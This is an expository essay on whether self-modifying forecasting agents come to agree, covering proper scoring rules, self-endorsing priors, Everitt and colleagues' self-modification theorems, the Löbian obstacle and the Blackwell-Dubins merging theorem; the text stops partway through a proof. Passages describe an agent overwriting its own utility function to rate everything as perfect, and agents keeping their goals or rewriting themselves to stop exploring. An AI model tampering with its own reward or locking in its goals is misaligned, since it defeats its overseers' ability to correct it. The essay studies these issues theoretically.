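# Do self-modifying agents converge on shared factual beliefs under repeated self-revision?

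## What self-revision and agreement mean here

A program that makes predictions follows some method, and a program with access to its own code can change that method repeatedly. The question is whether two such programs that start from different assumptions and rewrite themselves many times end up with the same beliefs about the world. This question joins two lines of research. Statisticians and philosophers have long asked whether observers who disagree at first come to agree as their shared evidence grows. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, traces that idea at least as far back as the probabilist Bruno de Finetti in 1937, and thinks that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the first general theorem on it in 1962. Separately, researchers in theoretical artificial intelligence study which features of a self-modifying program would survive its modifications.

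### Two weather forecasters

Suppose A and B are two weather programs. Every evening each outputs a probability of rain for the next day, and a day later both add the outcome to their records, which are identical. Each program forecasts with a predictor, a procedure that takes the observations so far and gives probabilities for what comes next, or for whether some statement is true. A predictor's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence.

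Suppose both programs entertain just two hypotheses. Under "wet", every day has a 70% chance of rain, whatever happened the day before. Under "dry", the chance is 30%. A starts out 80% confident in "wet" and B only 20%. A's first forecast is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and B's, by the same sum, is 0.38. Then it rains. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis H in the light of evidence E:

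P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

A's probability of "wet" rises from 0.80 to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. B's rises from 0.20 to 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37. Their forecasts for the following day are 0.66 and 0.45.

Philosophers disagree about whether either program has made a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Others hold that a given body of evidence allows exactly one state of belief. This dispute is about what A and B ought to believe, and one can study whether they will in fact come to agree without taking a side.

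In a self-revision, an agent replaces its own predictor with another one, chosen by the standards the agent holds at the time. For example, A might compare several forecasting methods using its current test and install the winner. The resulting predictor (or the whole resulting agent) is the successor. Because nobody outside A grades the candidates, A's starting assumptions can influence which successor it picks and, through that successor, all the later ones.

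### Learning and rewriting

A's confidence in "wet" rose from 0.80 to 0.90 because A applied the same method to one more record. Before the first day, that method already determined that A's confidence would be 0.90 if it rained. This change is learning. A would revise itself, in the sense used here, only if it replaced the method with a new one.

The difference is clear when A thinks of a new hypothesis, say that rain comes in ten-day cycles. Before the first day, A's odds on "wet" against "dry" were 4 to 1. A can use Bayes' rule to update those odds as records come in, but the rule does not set odds for a hypothesis A had never considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one repair, which keeps the old ratio and adds a term, so that 4:1 becomes 4:1:x. The repair does not fix x, so A and B could make this same revision with the same records and choose different values.

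The line between learning and self-revision depends partly on what we count as the agent's method. If A's designers had built in a rule for adding hypotheses on a schedule, the rule and the forecasts would together form one method, and A would only ever be learning. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) takes roughly this approach. It treats a change to the prediction model as part of the agent's definition, not as an action the agent chooses, on the ground that the existing model cannot evaluate a more accurate one in advance.

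Formal models of self-modification often do not let the agent rewrite its beliefs. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), the agent chooses at every step both an action and the policy it will follow at the next step, and it uses its beliefs about the world to evaluate that choice. The paper assumes that modifications do not affect these beliefs, as does *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). This assumption is reasonable for studying whether an agent will corrupt its goals or conduct, but it is less helpful for studying an agent that rewrites how it predicts.

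Most theorems about agreement concern learning. A theorem about A and B reading the same records forever does not cover the case where A installs a different predictor on day 400. Extending it to that case requires showing that A's whole chain of successors behaves like a single learner.

### Three questions about repeated revision

A₀ is the original program, A₁ is its successor, A₂ is the successor of A₁, and so on. A fixed point is a state that the revision process leaves unchanged. People who ask whether self-revising agents "converge" may be asking any of three questions, whose answers are easy to confuse: whether the chain settles at a fixed point, whether there is only one fixed point, or whether A's chain and B's chain reach the same one.

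Four toy rules are enough to distinguish them. Each rule revises a single probability x, and the two programs start from their first forecasts, 0.62 and 0.38. The rules are meant only to show which combinations are possible, and no sensible forecaster would use any of them.

| Revision rule | Does the chain settle? | Is there only one fixed point? | Do A and B reach the same one? |
|---|---|---|---|
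| Keep x as it is | Yes | No, every value is one | No, they stay at 0.62 and 0.38 |
| Replace x with 1 − x | No, it alternates | Yes, 0.5 | No, they swap places forever |
| Move x halfway towards 0.3 | Yes, in the limit | Yes, 0.3 | Yes, at 0.3 |
| Round x to the nearest of 0, 0.5 and 1 | Yes | No, there are three | Yes, at 0.5 |

If both chains settle and there is only one fixed point, they must agree. Having only one fixed point doesn't guarantee agreement, because a program may never reach it, as the alternating rule shows. Agreement is also possible with several fixed points. The rounding rule has three, and A and B still agree under it because both started near the same one.

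*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents whose actions can overwrite parts of their own policy. It defines an agent's "effective" policy as the limit of applying those overwrites repeatedly, and it has to assume that this limit exists and is unique. The assumption excludes loops of modification that never converge and cases where the outcome depends on the order of the changes. Uniqueness here applies to one agent with one starting policy, and does not imply that a different agent would end up with the same policy.

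Reflective consistency is the property of an agent that, on examining its own way of reasoning, sees no reason to change it. Such an agent has already settled, because it is at a fixed point. Reflective consistency doesn't tell us whether an agent that does want to change will ever stop changing, and it doesn't answer the other two questions for any agent. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), defines the term in its title as a feature that can take several values, where an agent with any one of the values wants to keep that value. Its main example is goals. Gandhi, offered a pill that would make him want to kill, refuses it because he can foresee what he would do afterwards and his present goals count that as a bad outcome. A machine that wants only to make paperclips would likewise refuse a pill that removed that goal. Both are reflectively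 consistent, but their goals remain as different as before. If priors behave like goals in this respect, self-inspection alone might never remove the difference between A's and B's priors, however often they repeated it.

Some writers use "reflectively consistent" loosely, for any agent that would approve of a successor like itself, even if it would also approve of different ones. The Alignment Forum's entry on *reflective stability* gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan it expects to be good enough. A satisficer will build another satisficer, but it may also build a maximizer, since it expects the maximizer to do well enough too. Similarly, a forecaster that accepted any successor with a tolerable expected error could drift from one method to another without ever finding fault with the one it was using. The entry reserves "reflectively stable" for an agent that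 will build only successors that think as it does in the relevant respect. That is closer to the strict sense of reflective consistency, in which an agent sees no reason to change.

### Five kinds of factual claim

Whether A and B agree also depends on what the belief is about. Evidence is most likely to make them agree on claims that their shared observations can test, such as whether it will rain tomorrow.

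An agent can settle other claims by computation alone, without new observations. For example, A can work out whether B's code, run on last year's records, gives a forecast above 0.5 for 1 January, but it may be unsure of the answer until it finishes the computation. Bayes' rule in its standard form does not allow this uncertainty, because it requires every logical truth to have probability 1 from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Einstein, who became more confident in general relativity in 1915 when he worked out that it entailed an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years.

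Some sentences are independent of a given set of axioms, which means the axioms can neither prove nor refute them. A program that reasons about its own reasoning soon encounters such sentences. For example, if A's axioms are true and include ordinary arithmetic, they can neither prove nor refute the statement that they never lead to a contradiction. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a machine that is considering a change to its source code and cannot affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound, meaning that whatever it proved was true. More computing time would not enable the machine to affirm this.

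The truth of some claims depends on what is forecast. If A announces that the coast road will be jammed on Saturday, enough drivers may stay at home to keep it clear. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a minimal example in which a machine queries an oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about what programs will output. The query is whether the machine's own probability of printing a 1 is greater than one half, and the machine then prints the opposite of what the oracle indicated. For such claims, A and B cannot simply wait and compare their forecasts with the facts, because a different forecast would have produced different facts.

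Finally, some claims can't be tested by any available observation. It either rained on a particular field on a particular day in the year 900 or it didn't, and if the rain left no trace, nobody will ever find out. Evidence about recent events can also be lost. In an example that the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher William Talbott, Bill is certain on the evening of 15 March 1989 that he is eating spaghetti, and a year later he has completely forgotten. A self-revising program can cause such a loss itself. If A's successor deletes old logs to save space, it can no longer check claims that the logs would have settled. The same sentence can therefore belong to different kinds at different times, depending on which records survive, how long the program has had to compute and which axioms it accepts.

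### Three grades of agreement

Agreement comes in degrees. The weakest concerns only the next observation: A's and B's probabilities for rain tomorrow get closer as the records grow. Two predictors' forecasts merge if they approach each other as both see more of the same evidence. More precisely, the largest gap between A's and B's probabilities for any event in some class, given everything seen so far, must shrink to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this weak merging when the class contains only events within a fixed number of upcoming observations, however large that number is.

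Agreement on the whole future is a far stronger requirement. The forecasts must agree on every event that an infinite run of weather could decide, including events that no finite number of days can settle, such as the exact long-run share of rainy days. Noguchi (2015), writing about repeated games, points out that players who discount the future have no use for information about infinitely distant events, so weak merging suits them better. Terms vary between papers. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (Al-Najjar and Shmaya, 2014) uses plain "merging" for agreement on the next period and "weak merging" for an even looser condition, in which the forecasts are close except on rare days.

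Two agents can agree in one grade and disagree completely in the other. Suppose A and B have new priors. A is certain that each day has a 30% chance of rain, independently of the others. B starts by treating every chance between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After n days, r of them rainy, Bayes' rule makes B's forecast for the next day (r + 1)/(n + 2). With 29 rainy days out of 98, that is exactly 0.30, so A and B give the same forecast for tomorrow. But A assigns probability 1 to the long-run share of rainy days being exactly 30%, while B assigns it probability 0, because B's belief is spread over a continuum of possible shares and gives no single share any weight. No finite record changes either probability. Al-Najjar and Shmaya use a similar case, with coin tosses, to distinguish predictions about the near future from predictions about the distant future.

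Two predictors can share every forecast while holding different underlying models, meaning different accounts of how the observations come about. Suppose A believes that each day's weather is a fresh toss of a fair coin, rain or no rain. B believes that the entire sequence of wet and dry days was settled before the first morning, and it gives every possible sequence equal probability. As the days pass, B rules out the sequences that the records contradict, so its belief closes in on the true one. But half the remaining probability is always on sequences with rain tomorrow, so B's forecast stays at 0.5, like A's. Al-Najjar and Shmaya, who take the example from earlier work on learnable models, describe these as two ways of decomposing a single process. A and B agree about the whole future from the first day onwards, but they disagree about whether chance plays any part in the weather. Rain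 records cannot separate the two models, because both assign the same probability to any given record.

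## Theorems on self-endorsement: why an agent tends to keep its own prior

Before A replaces its predictor, it has to compare the candidates, and it can only use its own probabilities to do so. Under the usual ways of scoring forecasts, A will therefore give its current predictor the best expected score, whatever its prior is. The same is true of B and its predictor.

### Why a forecaster expects its own forecasts to score best

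A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each combination of forecast and outcome. The Brier score, or squared error, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and a dry day as 0. A forecast of 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

Suppose A's probability of rain is p, and A is considering whether to announce some number q instead. The penalty it expects is

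p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Both sides multiply out to p − 2pq + q². The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so A's announcement can't change it. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so A expects a lower penalty from announcing p than from announcing anything else. A scoring rule is strictly proper if this holds for every p, and the equation proves that it does for the Brier score.

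If A's probability of rain is now 0.7 and B's is 0.4, they expect these penalties:

| | For announcing 0.7 | For announcing 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A expects | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| B expects | 0.33 | 0.24 |

A and B each expect that adopting the other's probability would raise their average penalty by 0.09. Each expects the midpoint, 0.55, to raise it by 0.0225, so neither would choose that either. These figures don't depend on the actual weather. If it rains on half of such days, A's average penalty will be 0.29 and B's 0.26. A would then do better to copy B, but A can't learn this from its own calculation.

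The result depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, A would expect a penalty of 0.42 from announcing 0.7 and only 0.30 from announcing 1, so it would install a successor that was certain of rain. B would expect 0.48 from announcing 0.4 and 0.40 from announcing 0, so its successor would be certain of dry weather. One round of self-revision would move their forecasts as far apart as possible. If both had started above 0.5, the same rule would have moved them both to 1, and their agreement would also have come from the scoring rule alone.

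The argument extends from a single forecast to a whole predictor. After any weather record, A expects the smallest penalty from its own predictor's probability for the next day. The same is therefore true of the total penalty over many days, averaged over all the records A thinks possible. So A expects no predictor that uses the same observations to beat its own.

The philosopher David Lewis named this property immodesty in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). A forecasting method is immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival, and Lewis thought it unreasonable to trust a method that wasn't. *Justifying Conditionalization* (2006), by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, applies similar reasoning to plans for revising one's probabilities when evidence arrives. It shows that under a strictly proper score, an agent expects the best result from conditionalization, which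 means applying Bayes' rule to its existing prior.

Under the revision rule "install whichever predictor has the lowest expected Brier penalty", every coherent prior is a fixed point, so A's chain and B's chain both settle immediately, but on different priors. A and B may still come to agree as the weather records grow, but only through learning, not through self-revision.

### Choosing one's own next policy

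In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Tom Everitt and colleagues study an agent that acts as well as forecasts. As in the 2020 model of bounded-rational agents, it chooses each action together with its next policy, a function from the history so far to the next choice. The agent has a belief ρ, which assigns a probability to each possible next observation, and an initial utility function u₁, which assigns every history a value between 0 and 1. It tries to maximize the sum of these values over time, giving later ones less weight.

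Whether and how an agent modifies itself depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at that time. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it overwrite its utility function with the constant 1. The hedonistic version does this and then rates every position as perfect. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but overlooks how a modification will affect its later actions, so it is indifferent between keeping a good policy and installing a disastrous one. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that the new policy will choose its later actions. It leaves the bug alone because a successor that rated every position as perfect would win fewer games.

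A forecaster could make the hedonistic mistake with its beliefs by letting each candidate successor grade itself. A predictor that assigns probability p to an event expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1. The forecaster would therefore install a successor that was certain about everything, whether or not its beliefs were true. The scoring argument avoids this because A grades every candidate by A's present probabilities.

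The paper's main theorem concerns realistic agents. If the initial policy is optimal by ρ and u₁, then every policy that later takes charge will choose actions that are just as good, by ρ and u₁, as those the initial policy would have chosen. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy has chosen optimally so far, and considers installing a successor that would act badly after some observation. Because ρ gives every observation a positive probability, installing that successor lowers the expected total below what the original policy would earn. The choice would then not be optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as a rewrite that saves computing time without changing its behaviour. The theorem covers only the histories that the agent's own choices lead to, so a successor may be badly designed for situations that never arise.

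ρ stays the same throughout the proof. The agent can replace its policy or, in a second version of the model, its utility function, but it has no action that replaces ρ. Formally, the assumption that modifications don't affect beliefs means that two histories with the same world actions and observations get the same forecast, even if the agent modified itself differently in each. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption, and think it reasonable if the agent's internals are secure enough that a self-modification cannot alter what it observes.

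The theorem therefore leaves open whether the agent would replace ρ if it could. It also constrains a successor's beliefs only where they affect its actions. Suppose A's only decision is whether to close the skylights, and the best policy is to close them whenever rain is more likely than not. A successor that forecasts a 0.9 chance of rain then acts like one that forecasts 0.6, and A may install either. This freedom disappears if A's utility is a strictly proper score on the forecasts it prints. A successor that printed anything other than ρ's forecast would then lower expected utility, so A's successors will print ρ's forecasts forever. B's successors will likewise keep printing the forecasts of B's ρ, even where those differ from A's.

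Self-modification could even prevent evidence from resolving a disagreement. Agents that explore too little can get stuck with a wrong model of the world, and one remedy is to have them occasionally take a random action. Everitt and colleagues point out that such exploration typically lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. Two agents could then each keep a false belief that one easy experiment would have corrected.

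Demski and colleagues prove related results for agents that always judge their options by their original prior. Evidence affects such an agent only through its policy, which specifies an action for each possible observation. They assume the world is "fair", meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. Any self-modifying policy is then exactly as good as one that behaves identically and modifies nothing, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

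A self-endorsement theorem needs a further assumption if the agent picks its actions one at a time. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, and doesn't remember the first press when it makes the second. It earns $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red, and nothing otherwise. If its prior makes it expect red on the other occasion, it will press red now. It would gain by rewriting itself to choose both presses together, although this would change how it decides, not its prior. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption and admit that the result is "still not very satisfying", because the agent's trust in itself comes from that assumption rather than from how it reasons.

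### A forecaster that expects the past not to repeat

In the entry that used Gandhi and his pill to make a point about goals, Yudkowsky extends the point to priors. He argues that a Bayesian agent wants to create copies of itself that have the same prior, or the same prior updated on evidence. We can expect a program that crashes on seeing a picture of a dolphin to repair that fault as it improves its general abilities, but a fault in its prior might survive all such improvement. His example is an agent vulnerable to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. If the agent's prior does not make the promise improbable enough to offset its size, the agent pays, and it finds nothing wrong when it checks the decision against the same prior.

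A reply beneath the entry suggests instead building a system that defers to the prior humans would endorse on reflection and treats its own as provisional. Two agents built this way would at least be trying to match the same prior. A further reply argues that this may not solve the problem, because the system has to model the humans, and the same flaw may reappear in its model of them.

An agent can have a very bad prior and still endorse it. In the essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky starts with a mild case. Nine balls come out of an urn, three red and six white. If the urn's maker fixed the chance of red by picking a random number between 0 and 1, the next ball is red with probability 4/11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour, the probability is 7/11. Two observers with these assumptions both began with a probability of 1/2 for red, and the same nine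 balls lowered one's estimate and raised the other's. The disagreement can't last here, because the second observer expects the urn to be empty after twenty draws.

Yudkowsky then imagines minds that believe, as a general rule, that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. If you ask them why they keep using a prior that always fails, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

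We can work this out exactly with Laplace's rule of succession, the formula (r + 1)/(n + 2) from the earlier rain example. *Derivation of Laplacian Smoothing* (Davis, 2021) traces the rule to Laplace's calculation of the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. After ten sunrises and no failures, the rule gives the next sunrise a probability of 11/12. The reversed rule swaps the counts, so after s sunrises and f failures it gives the next sunrise a probability of (f + 1)/(s + f + 2). After ten sunrises and no failures, that is 1/12.

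Suppose agent A uses Laplace's rule and agent B uses the reversed rule, which B also applies to its own record. B has bet against the sunrise on ten mornings and lost every time, though its first bet was arbitrary because the odds it assigned were even. With no successes and ten failures, the reversed rule gives B's next bet an 11/12 probability of success. B assigns the same probability to the sun staying down, so its opinion of its own reliability matches its forecast. B finds no fault by comparing expected scores either, because each agent expects a Brier penalty of 0.08 for its own forecast and 0.77 for the other's.

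Over the ten sunrises, A's actual penalties add up to about 0.56 and B's to about 6.5. B would switch to A's rule if it chose its successors by their past scores. But choosing this way assumes that a predictor that has done well will keep doing well, and B believes the opposite.

### Whether such priors can exist

Yudkowsky mentions these minds together with others that consider simpler theories less likely to be correct. The opening post of *What is an anti-Occamian prior*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises a mathematical objection to the second kind. It measures a hypothesis's complexity by the number of bits needed to write it down. Suppose a 13-bit hypothesis has a probability of 0.01%. At most 9,999 others can be as likely, since the probabilities of rival hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1. If the longest of these takes 27 bits, every hypothesis of 28 bits or more is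 less likely than the 13-bit one. So with infinitely many hypotheses, no prior can favour the more complex hypothesis in every comparison unless it gives every hypothesis probability zero.

The objection is correct, but it only constrains the far end of the list of hypotheses, where they are most complex. One answer in the discussion takes the N simplest hypotheses, for some absurdly large N, and ranks them in reverse, so that the simplest is the least likely. The remaining probability can be divided among the infinitely many other hypotheses in any way. An agent with this prior would favour the more complex hypothesis in every comparison it actually made.

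The objection does not apply to the reversed Laplace rule, because the rule does not rank hypotheses by complexity. After every finite record it gives the next outcome a probability between 0 and 1, and multiplying these probabilities together produces a coherent, though odd, prior over infinite sequences. Under Laplace's rule, two sunrises and one failure have a probability of 1/12 in any order. Under the reversed rule the order matters: sunrise, failure, sunrise has a probability of 1/6, and sunrise, sunrise, failure has a probability of 1/8. B therefore has to believe that each outcome makes its own repetition less likely, not that the sun rises with some fixed but unknown chance. The rule is also easy to state, so even a prior that favours simple hypotheses can give it some weight.

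B's stubbornness depends on B giving Laplace's rule no weight at all. The reversed rule gives ten sunrises in a row a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/11, or about 1 in 40 million, while Laplace's rule gives them 1/11. Suppose B had started out 99% confident in the reversed rule and 1% confident in Laplace's. After ten sunrises, the odds would be more than 36,000 to 1 in favour of Laplace's rule, and B's forecasts would be almost the same as A's. A commenter on *What is an anti-Occamian prior* similarly concludes that, under a prior over computer programs, a pattern-breaking hypothesis will lose to its rivals if the pattern holds, unless the prior penalizes those rivals for length at a faster than exponential rate.

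Yudkowsky does not expect self-examination to rule out minds like B. In *My Kind of Reflection* he points out that five accurate maps of a city will agree, but so will one imaginary map and four copies of it. A chain of successors that all endorse each other could be like those copies. He also raises the worry that most minds, if generated at random and left to become reflectively coherent, would be wrong. He answers that evolution did not generate human minds at random, and that natural selection would have quickly eliminated anti-Laplacian ones. That answer relies on a test from outside the mind, because B loses its bets against the sunrise every morning whether or not it approves of them.

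### When an agent would change its prior after all

In the essay *Reflective Bayesianism*, Abram Demski argues that an agent can use Bayesian reasoning without endorsing it. He accepts the core of the scoring argument, which is that an agent that has fully worked out another distribution and thinks it better than its own should already have switched. But he thinks it is a mistake to apply this to distributions the agent has not worked out. You can believe that someone else knows more than you do without knowing exactly what they believe, and you can likewise trust a computation over your own judgment without knowing its result.

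For example, suppose A must give a probability that the smallest prime factor of 8,051 ends in a 3, and it has not yet factorized the number. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so A might announce 0.25 and expect a penalty of about 0.19. Or it could install a successor that factorizes the number first and then announces 1 or 0. A doesn't know which the successor will announce, but it expects a penalty of zero. This is consistent with the scoring theorem because the theorem assumed a fixed q, whereas A knows that the successor's forecast will vary with the truth. The factors are 83 and 97, so if B makes the same change, both agents end up at 1, whatever they thought before. Self-revision can therefore produce agreement without new observations on questions that computation can settle.

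An agent also tends to keep its prior when its code only approximates that prior. Suppose A's official prior covers a million weather models, but its code consults only the hundred fastest. A will welcome a successor that consults more of the million. Repeated revision will bring A's forecasts closer to A's official prior and B's forecasts closer to B's, so A and B will come to agree only if their official priors already agreed.

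Doubt about the prior itself is harder to represent. Demski describes an agent that watches tosses of a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them. With a fair coin, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the agent goes back and forth between the hypotheses forever. Whenever it is nearly sure of one of them, its forecast is close to 1/3 or 2/3 and its average penalty is about 0.278, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5. Demski argues that the agent could prefer to abandon Bayes' rule here and settle on even odds or, better still, add a fair coin to its hypotheses.

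However, an agent that relies only on the two-hypothesis prior has no reason to make this change. Under that prior, the coin is biased, Bayes' rule will soon reveal which way, and a constant forecast of 0.5 will score 0.028 worse per toss from then on. The agent will want the change only if it has some opinion that the prior leaves out, such as a suspicion that both hypotheses are wrong. If it can assign a probability to this suspicion and say what it would expect if the suspicion were true, we can treat the suspicion as part of a larger prior, and the change of mind is ordinary learning. If it can't, the scoring theorem does not predict what it will do.

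Demski also considers agents that watch their own calibration. If a forecaster is calibrated, events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. An agent that keeps giving a probability of 1/3 that the next digit of 010101… is a 1 will notice that half the digits are 1s, and it can raise its forecast to 1/2 without spotting the pattern. But two calibrated forecasters can still disagree. On this sequence, an agent that always forecasts 1/2 is calibrated, and so is one that knows the pattern and alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1. Demski adds that calibration may be computationally hard to achieve in general.

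He concludes that a Bayesian reasoner does not necessarily want to remain one. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, because Yudkowsky says only that priors are consistent under reflection "by default". An agent keeps its prior when it can fully evaluate the alternatives and they contain no information it lacks. An agent with limited computing power rarely meets both conditions, at least on questions that more computation would help answer.

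### Agents that rewrite themselves only on proof

A more cautious agent would require proof that a rewrite is an improvement, rather than rely on expected scores alone. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design, the Gödel machine. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, the machine can rewrite any part of its own code at every step, but makes only those rewrites that it has proved beneficial for its expected future utility. The axioms used in these proofs include the machine's assumptions about its environment, so two Gödel machines with different assumptions could accept different rewrites, each with a valid proof.

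A difficulty arises when the successor will act on its own proofs. Suppose A₀ is considering a successor A₁ that will take an action only after proving that the action achieves their shared goal. A₀ cannot foresee every proof that A₁ will find, so, as *The Loebian Obstacle and Why You Should Care* explains, it has to prove that any action A₁ proves will achieve the goal really does achieve it. If A₁ uses the same axioms as A₀, this amounts to A₀ proving that its own axioms can be trusted.

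Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in answer to a question from Leon Henkin, prevents this. Write □φ for "the system proves φ". The theorem states that if a system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ. A system can therefore prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only for sentences it can prove anyway. If it proved this for every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including the false ones. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives a derivation that runs roughly as follows:

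1. Assume that the system proves □φ → φ.
2. Construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ. In words, ψ states "if the system proves this sentence, then φ".
3. If the system proves ψ, then it also proves □ψ → φ, by step 2. It can check its own proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ as well, and the two together give φ. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Combining this with the assumption in step 1, the system proves □ψ → φ.
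5. By step 2 this is equivalent to ψ, so the system proves ψ.
6. Having proved ψ, it can prove □ψ, and then step 4 gives φ.

Deriving Löb's theorem requires a self-referring sentence and a system that can combine its proofs and recognize what it has proved. Ahrenbach shows that standard logics of belief satisfy the same conditions if we read □ as "the agent believes" and let the agent consider sentences about its own beliefs. The most common of these logics assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction, but together with Löb's theorem, this assumption implies that the agent does believe one.

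Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff named the resulting problem for self-modifying programs the Löbian obstacle, in work that Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves successors very similar to itself, which approve similar successors, like the repeating tiles of a floor. If approval requires proof, each agent may have to give its successor weaker axioms than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₈. After ten rewrites the chain reaches T₀, and any further rewrite must either use something weaker than ordinary arithmetic or go ahead without the required proof.

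The obstacle applies to general trust in a successor. A₀ can still approve a successor whose every action it can check in advance, but that would defeat the purpose of building a more capable one. Demski and colleagues repeat Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, which requires a theory of trust to allow for successors whose decisions the original agent cannot predict.

Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods of avoiding it but regarded them as only a partial solution. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics of knowledge and belief in which the derivation fails. *Paradoxes of rational agency*, the 2013 paper about a machine that could not affirm its own soundness, replaces provability with "assertibility" and builds systems that can verify their own soundness in that sense. Limiting computing power does not solve the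 problem by itself, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, introduces a version of Löb's theorem that applies to systems with limited memory and processing speed.

Another approach has the agent approve its successors by probability instead of proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, have a form of probabilistic self-trust. The scoring argument applies again to an agent that uses this approach, because the probabilities come from its own prior.

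### Two agents with different axioms

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes trust by proof, assuming that all the agents share the same axioms. If two agents' axioms differ, the outcome depends on how they differ.

Suppose agent A reasons in T₁ and agent B in T₀. A can prove that whatever B proves is true, so A could accept an agent like B as its successor. B cannot prove the same about A. The two never contradict each other, but A holds some beliefs that B cannot justify.

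A lasting conflict is possible when the axioms disagree about an independent sentence. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is both larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory can neither refute nor prove it, provided those axioms are consistent. Suppose A adds the hypothesis to the standard axioms and B adds its denial. Each can prove that one of the other's axioms is false, so neither will accept the other as a successor, and neither will meet a contradiction that forces it to change its axioms. They still agree on every statement of ordinary arithmetic that either can prove, including statements about what a given program will output, because neither addition yields new theorems of arithmetic. Using weaker axioms in later successors may not end the conflict, since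 A's chain can keep the hypothesis at every stage and B's chain can keep the denial.

Self-examination does reveal problems with some axioms. Suppose B instead adds to arithmetic the sentence "arithmetic leads to a contradiction". If arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding this sentence does not make B's axioms inconsistent. But because those axioms include arithmetic, B can prove that they lead to a contradiction. When B examines its reasoning, it therefore finds a reason to change it, whereas an agent that had added the opposite sentence would not.

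How A's weather forecasts respond to evidence depends on whether its axioms assert a fact or only a prior. If A has an axiom that every day has a 30% chance of rain, no record will contradict it, because any sequence of wet and dry days is possible at 30%. If A's axioms instead specify a prior over many possible chances, A can prove what its forecast should be after each record, and the forecast will move with the evidence. B can do the same from a different prior, and both proofs will be correct. Whether the two forecasts approach each other depends on the priors and the records, and neither agent can change that by proving more theorems.

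## Theorems on shared evidence: when different priors lead to the same forecasts

Self-examination usually leaves A and B with the priors they started from, so most agreement between them must come from evidence. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that two predictors reading the same growing record will eventually give nearly the same probability to every future event, as long as neither has ruled out something the other thinks possible.

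Mathematicians call this condition absolute continuity. A's predictor is absolutely continuous with respect to B's if every event with positive probability under A's also has positive probability under B's. B may consider an event a million times less likely than A does, but not give it probability zero. The condition is more demanding than it looks because it also applies to long-run events, such as the long-run share of rainy days being exactly 30%.

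### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* states the theorem in terms of dₙ, the largest gap after n observations between A's and B's probabilities for any event in the infinite future. If A's predictor is absolutely continuous with respect to B's, then dₙ shrinks to zero with probability 1 under A's predictor. If B's predictor is also absolutely continuous with respect to A's, the same is true under B's predictor.

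The proof tracks Zₙ, the probability A gave to the first n observations divided by the probability B gave them.

1. B expects tomorrow's ratio to equal today's on average. If A's probability of rain is a and B's is b, rain multiplies the ratio by a/b and a dry day multiplies it by (1 − a)/(1 − b). Weighted by B's probabilities, these average a + (1 − a) = 1. By a theorem of Joseph Doob, a quantity that never falls below zero and has no expected drift must settle down, so B is certain that Zₙ approaches some final value Z. A is certain of it too, because A gives probability zero to anything B has ruled out.
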